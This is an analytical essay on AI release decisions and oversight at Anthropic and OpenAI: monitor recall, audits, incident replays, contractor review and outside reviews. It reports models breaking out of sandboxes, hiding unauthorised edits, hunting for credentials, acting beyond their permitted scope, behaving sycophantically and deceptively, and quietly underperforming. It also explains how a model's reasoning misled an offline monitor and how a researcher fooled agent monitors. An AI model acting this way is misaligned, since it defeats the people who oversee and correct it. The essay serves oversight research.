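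Filters then screen the monitor's flags, and they can greatly reduce a chain's recall by removing true ones. Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the filters passed on four, or 80%. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If the 80% rate is right, a bad final step in a coding session has a 0.25 × 0.93 × 0.8 = 19% chance of being sampled, flagged and passed on. Those factors come from different tests, so 19% is only a rough guide, and it doesn't include misses by staff.

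The number of cases that staff can read also limits the system. In April the monitor flagged 1% of traffic and the filters removed 95% of the flags, leaving one item in 2,000. At that rate, staff who read 50 cases a week could cover 100,000 monitored items a week. At higher volumes, the cases they read depend on how well the summarising tool ranks the remaining flags, and Anthropic has not published a recall figure for the ranking alone.

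### A hidden defect that an audit missed

Anthropic also tests its alignment audits, in which investigators look for bad behaviour in a finished model. Its researchers train a model to misbehave and see whether the investigators find the problem. The audits succeeded in the first three exercises but failed in the fourth, where the model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file.

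Counting three of the four exercises as successes is generous, because in one of those three, a fully automated audit identified only 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. One of the models it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which is relevant to the sabotage Anthropic worries about most.

Two other checks caught the defect that the fourth audit missed. Offline monitoring flagged the model's harmful behaviour, and the training monitor flagged the data that had produced it. This is evidence that one check can catch what another misses, although it comes from one model. However, Anthropic's ordinary internal use wouldn't have triggered the behaviour, so in practice the offline monitor would have had nothing to flag.

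### Replaying the July incidents

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic tested whether its current checks would have caught the break-ins. It concentrated on the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

| Check | What it looks for | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Dangerous behaviour as it happens, which they block | Caught it reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Prohibited cyber activity, which they block | Would have blocked all three |
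| Auto-mode classifiers | Dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of three |
| New offline monitors | Sabotage and extreme recklessness, using the reasoning text | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

The offline monitors missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed. The model's reasoning misled the monitor in this case, although in the SHADE-Arena tests the monitor did slightly better when the tested model reasoned at length.

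In another Anthropic experiment, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from the incident, without what had come before, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs might therefore have been harder to fool. But it would lose useful evidence in other cases, so it would probably be better to run it alongside the existing monitor and act on a flag from either.

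The good results in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Catching three incidents out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 37%, even if the incidents were a fair sample. Anthropic built its new live monitoring after it knew what had happened in those incidents. The classifiers that would have blocked all three weren't running at the time, because Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with those safeguards off.

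### Rates per action and rates per incident

The July attacks came from runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A monitor can classify every action in a run that long, so a developer can report either the share of actions flagged or the share of incidents caught, and these rates can differ widely.

If an attack takes 1,000 actions and the monitor flags 1% of them, it misses 99% of the actions but still produces ten flags. The review catches the incident if one flag is enough to make somebody look. However, Anthropic's April monitor also flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic. If a harmless session of the same length also produces ten flags, staff have no reason to open the one with the attack instead. A monitor that flagged 500 of the 1,000 actions would make the attack stand out, but it could still be too late if its first flag came after the model had broken in.

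Pooling the actions from several incidents can make a monitor look much better than it is. A monitor that flags 900 of the 1,000 actions in one long attack and none of the actions in nine short attacks of ten actions each has flagged 83% of the harmful actions but caught only one of the ten incidents.

A low rate of findings can be similarly misleading. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the monitor's recall. If recall is 90%, the true rate is at most about 0.011%, but if recall is 10%, it could be up to about 0.1%. The rate per session could also be much higher than the rate per completion. If a typical session had 200 completions and each bad one fell in a different session, 0.01% of completions would be 2% of sessions.

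## Release decisions where a problem was missed, outweighed or caught

After the monitors, testers and auditors report, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Four such decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic can be reconstructed in some detail, mostly from what the companies said afterwards.

A model can be released with a defect because no check covered it, because a check missed it, or because a check flagged it and the people in charge gave the flag too little weight. The developer needs a new test in the first case and a better test in the second. In the third, it needs a different decision rule, and more testing would help little.

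### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had run.

| Check | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
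| Offline evaluations | How does the model score on fixed sets of maths, coding, chat and personality questions? | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Does the model behave well when experienced staff talk to it? | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Can a malicious user do direct harm with it, and how does it answer questions on subjects such as suicide? | No problem reported |
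| A/B test | Do a small number of real users like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage? | They seemed to |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

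The testers' unease was therefore the only warning. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users in the trial had liked it. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see a problem. They changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says launching was the wrong call. The blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the expert testers. That seems right, although a sycophancy test would have given the testers firmer evidence.

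The A/B test was a particularly poor reason to overrule them. OpenAI suspects that the update became sycophantic partly because training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so a model trained to give answers that users approve of was likely to do well whether or not it was sycophantic.

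A clean result is reassuring only if the check would probably have caught the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 23% chance of being bad (8 in 35). Now suppose it also passes an A/B test that 90% of sound updates pass, and that an update's chance of passing depends only on whether it is bad. If 30% of bad updates pass, the chance that this one is bad falls to 9%. If 90% of bad updates pass, it stays at 23%.

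A 23% risk might not justify cancelling an update, but OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days to work out what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI has since said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. This brings the review closer to an any-flag rule and will cause more false alarms. In the example, 27 of the 35 updates that made testers uneasy were sound. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to estimate how many false alarms the new rule will cause.

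### The first internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was far more capable than its previous models. It normally let employees use a new model as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours, and a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. Among other things, they examined:

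- how the model behaved in simulated situations, both normally and with its awareness of being tested suppressed;
- whether it could evade safeguards or hide its abilities;
- what it did with a week of real prompts from employees' coding agents;
- whether security specialists could get it to steal cryptographic keys or the model's own weights (the files that make up the model).

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help with theft even under pressure. The model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps that it claimed to have completed. The team recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and employees got access on 24 February.

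Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model published an employee's code-related material on GitHub against that person's wishes. When it was asked to stop one evaluation, it took down similar evaluations belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It searched computer processes for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. In rare cases it hid what it had done, for instance by keeping an unauthorised edit out of a file's change history.

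Anthropic says that it was not aware of this level of risk when it first deployed these versions, and that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use. One of the worst incidents, however, occurred in a behavioural test of a version that employees were already using. A simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox, and the model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

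The 24-hour review had little chance of finding behaviour this rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. By the rule of three, a team would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so the team would have needed roughly 30,000 completions or more for the same chance of seeing one.

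Anthropic's automated auditor also struggles to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where much of this behaviour occurred. Because access was restricted to a small group, the model was used for fewer kinds of work, and the short deadline led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. The problem was missed mostly because no check covered the situations where it occurred. Anthropic had a partial warning from loosely similar behaviour in training, but nobody knew how that behaviour would carry over to real work. Its review of training found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes.

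The tests were correct about the model's choices. When Anthropic assessed these separately from the model's abilities, every version it had used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The danger came from the model's greater skill and from employees who trusted it with more access and less supervision. If a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, it is five times as harmful, but a test that counts only how often it misbehaves will show an improvement.

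Anthropic considers the 24-hour review worthwhile and will repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools employees use. It changed the model's training in response to the incidents and believes the final version is greatly improved. In its risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

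Internal use exposed problems that the tests had missed, so it can fairly be called a successful check. But Anthropic's staff had already lost work and seen internal material published, and some outside pilot users had also received early versions. A developer that relies on internal use to find defects has to accept any damage the model does before someone notices them.

### The choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5

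For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had to choose between two finished models. It had trained version one on early examples of what it calls alignment environments, and version two without them. In one type of environment, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it had doubts about the quality of the alignment environments, little evidence that they helped, and weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

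Alignment tests showed a small regression in version two. The difference was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before, and version two still scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found version two much more usable. Anthropic concluded that customers probably would too and released it, but doesn't say who made the final choice.

Anthropic investigated after Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the alignment environments was a mistake. It no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it thinks leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

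The best evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment environments. They tested it for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. However, the copy wasn't version one, and its environments were more varied than the early ones Anthropic had dropped. So the experiment makes it likely that such training helps, but it can't show that version one would have behaved better during the incident.

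Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview was also less reassuring than it had seemed. On the later test of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incident, so its release tests could show the two models as roughly equal even though Mythos 5 was clearly worse on biased reasoning.

Mythos 5 also stood out in the simulated hacking exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. 82% of its runs were severely harmful, more than twice the rate of any of the seven other models tested. Anthropic had never tested a model in such a situation before the incidents. It has since made the exercise a standard part of its pre-release testing, and is adding tests with impossible tasks, sessions of thousands of steps and several agents.

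The choice therefore involved two failures. No test covered the conditions that produced the worst behaviour, and Anthropic set aside a faint warning from the tests that were run.

The comparison was also flawed because the two versions differed in another way. Version two's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and employees may have preferred it mostly for that reason. A third version, with both the alignment environments and the new penalty, would have shown whether Anthropic had to give up any alignment training to get a more usable model. Training one would have taken time and computing power, but the company could have tried it on a smaller model first.

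### Why a difference within normal variation can still be real

Anthropic hasn't published the two versions' scores, so take an invented case. Version one misbehaves in 5% of test scenarios and version two in 6%. Scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

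1 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or from −1.8 to +3.8 points.

Version two could be somewhat better than version one, or its rate of misbehaviour could be 3.8 points higher, an increase of three quarters. A developer that reads "within normal variation" as "no difference" has picked one value from this range, and it isn't the most likely one. With no other information about the versions, the odds would be about three to one that version two was worse.

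A test this noisy will also miss most real regressions. If version two's true misbehaviour rate were 2 points higher, a relative increase of 40%, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about 71% of the time.

The developer's next step depends on the source of the variation. If scores vary when the same model is retested, more repeats will narrow the interval. With eight repeats for each version and the same average scores, it would run from about 0 to 2 points.

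If the variation comes from differences between training runs, more testing of the two finished models can't show whether the missing environments caused the difference. It can still show which model misbehaves more, and that is what matters for a release, because the extra misbehaviour affects customers in the same way whether it comes from the training recipe or from chance in a single training run. Variation between runs is therefore a poor reason to ignore a worse score, even though it is a good reason to be cautious about blaming the recipe.

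A stricter decision rule would put the burden of proof on the riskier option. The MASAI trial did this with its 20% limit on any rise in interval cancers. In the invented case, the same limit would allow version two a misbehaviour rate of at most 6%. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.8%, so it would fail until further tests ruled out a rate above 6%. The developer would have to set the limit before seeing the scores, and would sometimes reject an acceptable version.

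Reviewers should compare each new version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, small regressions can add up. Five increases of 1 percentage point, each within normal variation, would raise the rate of misbehaviour from 5% to 10%.

Anthropic's doubts about the environments made its decision more defensible at the time than it looks now. Even so, it counted employees' impressions in version two's favour without counting a measured regression in alignment against it. Anthropic says it won't accept this sort of compromise with more powerful models.

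### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar trade-off but cancelled the release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to stop before finishing a task.

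Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found two problems. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. The other problem concerned what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, meaning whether a model stays within the task it has permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model carrying on without asking the user and sometimes turning to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

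Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The coverage by Digital Trends and Rai doesn't give test scores, a pass mark or the names of the people who made the final decision, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have released it six months earlier.

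The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let deception and other behaviour problems block a launch. But any of three other developments could also have made OpenAI more cautious about a result that it might once have accepted. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training that month, which followed an agent's escape from its network restrictions.

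OpenAI is looking for the cause of the regression. It plans to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The eventual findings may explain why the model got worse, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had released it. OpenAI acted on the two problems the tests caught, but nobody knows how many other defects the model had, because the public never used it.

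### Reports of time pressure on testing

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

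The newspaper's reporters saw messages in which the employees raised these concerns, so the warnings are well documented. The claim that nothing changed is supported only by the employees' account. The report describes hurried testing, not cancelled or shortened tests, and it is unclear whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. If the employees' account is accurate, the decision-makers gave too little weight to a warning about a gap in coverage that could have hidden many other defects.

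Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company held back some larger reinforcement learning runs while it set stricter security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Pusateri also said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent security researchers reported, but the researchers say it initially disregarded them.

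Time pressure limits what a review can find even if nobody skips a test. If staff have time to read only a tenth as many transcripts and find no defects, the upper limit they can put on the defect rate is ten times higher, but the summary for decision-makers may still read "no defects found". Reporting the number of transcripts read would at least show that the evidence is weaker. A deadline also makes it harder to act on a late warning, because the only choices left may be to release the model or miss the date.

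### Which decisions become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers make the wrong decision, because outsiders mostly hear about a release decision when the defect becomes obvious, a journalist finds out, or the company chooses to publish. ChatGPT's users noticed the sycophancy within days because so many of them encountered it at once. If a model occasionally weakened the security of the code it wrote, the developer might never trace the problem back to a release decision or publish a post-mortem.

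Selection also makes overruled warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a developer releases 12 updates that testers feel uneasy about, 3 of them cause public trouble, and the developer publishes a post-mortem on each of those 3. Someone who reads only the post-mortems will conclude that the testers were right every time, although only 3 of the 12 warnings have been confirmed. Some of the other 9 may also have been right, because those updates may have defects that nobody has noticed.

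The companies also write most of the explanations for these decisions. Anthropic attributes its Mythos 5 mistake to imperfect information. That may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it without the original scores and the discussion that followed. Blocked releases are also under-reported, because a developer can quietly drop a weak version if it hasn't announced a launch.

A developer could avoid much of this bias in its own records by logging every warning, and who raised it, before the release decision, then adding what the decision-makers did and why. Six months later, somebody would check what had happened in every case, including the ones that caused no trouble. The developer would then know how often each kind of warning turned out to be right, which it needs to know to decide how much weight to give a tester's unease.

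## What contractors and outside reviewers add

A developer's staff share instructions, tools and deadlines, so they may also share blind spots. Contractors and outside reviewers could notice what staff miss, but only if they look at different material or ask different questions. A contractor who follows the developer's checklist, or an expert who reads only the developer's report, may well miss the same problems.

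### Checking contractors' work

Many contractors choose the better of two answers from a model, and the developer uses their choices in RLHF. Others try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) or read transcripts for problems the monitors missed. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among Anthropic's sources of data. Anthropic says both staff and outsiders red-team its models for deception and jailbreaks, among other things.

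Developers don't routinely publish a miss rate for contractors, and one can't be calculated from the ratings, because a contractor who has to choose between two harmful answers still picks one of them. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited a widely used set of ratings, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, because the quality of such feedback was still unclear.

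A common check on raters is how often they agree. In published work on this kind of training, raters have agreed with one another, or with the developer's researchers, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If every comparison had a right answer and each rater independently got it wrong with probability e, two raters would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The observed agreement would then mean that each rater is wrong about 15% to 21% of the time. The true error rate could be lower, because many comparisons have no clear right answer, or higher, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

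Agreement between contractors is even less informative when defects are rare. Suppose two contractors read the same 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a defect, and each flags 10 of the 20 and nothing else.

| Defects that both flag | Transcripts they agree on | Defects found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | 99% | 15 of 20 |
| 0 | 98% | 20 of 20 |

Each contractor misses half the defects in every row, and the pair with perfect agreement finds the fewest. A vendor that keeps the contractors who agree most with their colleagues could therefore make an any-flag review worse. A developer could test whether contractors add anything by giving them and its own staff the same seeded transcripts and counting the defects that only the contractors catch.

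Outside specialists are much scarcer than contractors. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it couldn't. MCNAIR, which assessed that conclusion from public evidence, says the conclusion depends mostly on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Even if three randomly chosen experts all found a model unhelpful, as many as 63% of such experts could still find it helpful.

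### Eleven months without filters

Contractors use the models as well as judging them, so a review has to cover that use too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a large gap in the company's bioweapon filters on its human feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. These figures are Anthropic's own, but the detailed counts come from The Next Web's account of the report.

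The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters' blocking and the logging, so later reviews never received the traffic. This is a common-cause failure, because a single setting disabled two layers that were supposed to back each other up.

Suppose the filters miss 10% of dangerous requests and the later review independently misses 20%, so 2% get past both. If 5% of dangerous requests pass through a platform where neither layer works, the joint miss rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%. The increase depends on the platform's share of dangerous requests, which could be much larger than its share of all traffic. Someone who knew about the gap would have sent all their dangerous requests through that platform, and both layers would have missed every one.

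Vetting users might have compensated for the missing filters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of people exempt from the filters among the company's safeguards. On the feedback platforms, however, outside vendors did the vetting. Anthropic now says many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

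Staff could have exposed the gap by sending one obviously prohibited question through each platform and checking whether the filter blocked it and whether the attempt appeared in the log. One question per platform would have been enough, because a filter that is switched off blocks nothing.

In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company now says its assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has retroactively raised the February rating to low. It also believes the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. That seems right, since whatever led the company to overlook 50,000 people could have led it to overlook another group.

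### What the later search can rule out

The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent on the platforms during the gap, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source | Flagged | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
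| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

Staff read all of the 62 transcripts, so there is no sampling error for that group. They read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and by the rule of three, adjusted for the small total, up to about 34 of the 378 could be cases of misuse. Anthropic was probably right to expect that nearly all of these were ordinary work. But a malicious contractor would have had good reason to seek a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions attract no suspicion. At six minutes each, staff could have read the other 348 in about 35 hours, which seems like little work to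 rule out such a case. Anthropic also set aside the 757 transcripts from its own teams, on the assumption that no employee misused the models.

Neither the 62 nor the 30 puts an upper limit on how much misuse remains in the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. That amount depends on the model's recall. The search also covered only what people wrote, so it might have missed someone who drew out a dangerous answer with a series of innocent-looking questions.

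Anthropic could have used the red-teaming to estimate that recall, because vendors' work records should show which sessions were meant to produce harmful biological content. If there were 400 such sessions and Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them, its recall would be about 95%. If there were 1,000 and it flagged the same number, its recall would be about 38%. Even the 95% figure would apply mainly to people who ask openly, as red-teamers often do.

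In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the same platforms that its own checks had missed. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

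### METR's review of the February report

Outside experts can also examine the reasoning behind a decision. Anthropic has tried this since at least October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on misalignment risk with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. In early 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly.

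METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's argument that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, for example by speeding up AI development until people lost control of it. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

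METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises several objections:

- The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.
- The survey introduced itself as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading over the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards low answers.
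- METR's own experiments suggest that people are poor at judging how much AI affects their work.
- A model could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields but didn't argue for this.

Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The follow-up was in effect a confirmation chain, because Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Also questioning a few of the other 11, chosen at random, would have made the follow-up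 more balanced.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. From the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Because METR judged the reasoning separately from the conclusion, it could accept the conclusion and still report that the argument for it was weak, which a simple approval would have hidden.

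However, months of safe public use can't support a decision made before release. A reviewer judging Opus 4.6 in advance would have relied much more on the survey.

Agreement on "very low" is also hard to interpret because the rating has no numerical definition. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi, judging the same report, leaned towards "medium". Without a definition, readers can't tell how much of that disagreement is about the danger itself rather than the meaning of the rating.

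### What the review could not have caught

METR began its official review on 6 March and finished on 27 April. Anthropic's employees had been using the far more capable Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the review didn't apply to that model. An outside review that takes seven weeks can improve the next assessment, but it is unlikely to change a decision the company has already made.

METR also didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and the gap on the feedback platforms was still open when it started work. Reading those sections probably wouldn't have revealed the gap, because Anthropic had left the platforms out. To notice this coverage miss, METR would have needed a separate list of everyone with access to the models.

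Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive details from METR's findings or veto publication of the whole review. It made no redactions. METR was free throughout to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

The review had some effect. METR dropped two objections from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements. These corrections are useful but small compared with the survey's weakness.

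### When Anthropic must commission an outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In August, Anthropic judged that its models couldn't yet replace its researchers and had not doubled the pace of progress.

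The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also demand a review. Anthropic gave it this power in April, along with the power to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). As of the August report, the Trust had not demanded a review.

The conditions for a full review are stricter than those METR worked under. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

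The timing of outside review is still a weakness. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. Even then, many releases would fall between reviews, because Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model.

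The policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this check wouldn't assess whether the conclusions were right. An auditor could confirm that the company had completed every required step in February and still not notice the missing platforms.

### Reviewers with more access

For the August report, Anthropic also used a copy of Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer, with strengths almost opposite to METR's. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it criticised one section as too reassuring, pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called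 the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't address the first two in more detail before publication.

The model could check the draft against records that METR never saw, which evidently produced useful criticism. But it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots.

An outside reviewer can have both independence and access. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks, and current models would find such attacks very hard. That conclusion holds only while a model has to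 write its plans where a monitor can read them.

thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those it already knew about. This is direct evidence that an outsider can find different defects. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the company's list was incomplete and one person added to it within weeks. A capture-recapture estimate of how many remain would need the number of known vulnerabilities that the researcher also found independently.

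In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see problems that never reach a report, and see them early enough to influence a release. But they would depend on the company for access, and might soften their criticism to keep it or gradually adopt the company's assumptions. OpenAI's first group has already drawn complaints about narrow access.

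Outsiders also need a way to tell whether confidentiality has changed the findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Embedded evaluators could publish a similar statement about access, listing the systems they asked to inspect and the requests the company refused. They should also choose some of their material themselves, because an evaluator who can examine only the monitors the company offers can't discover a platform where no monitor is running.
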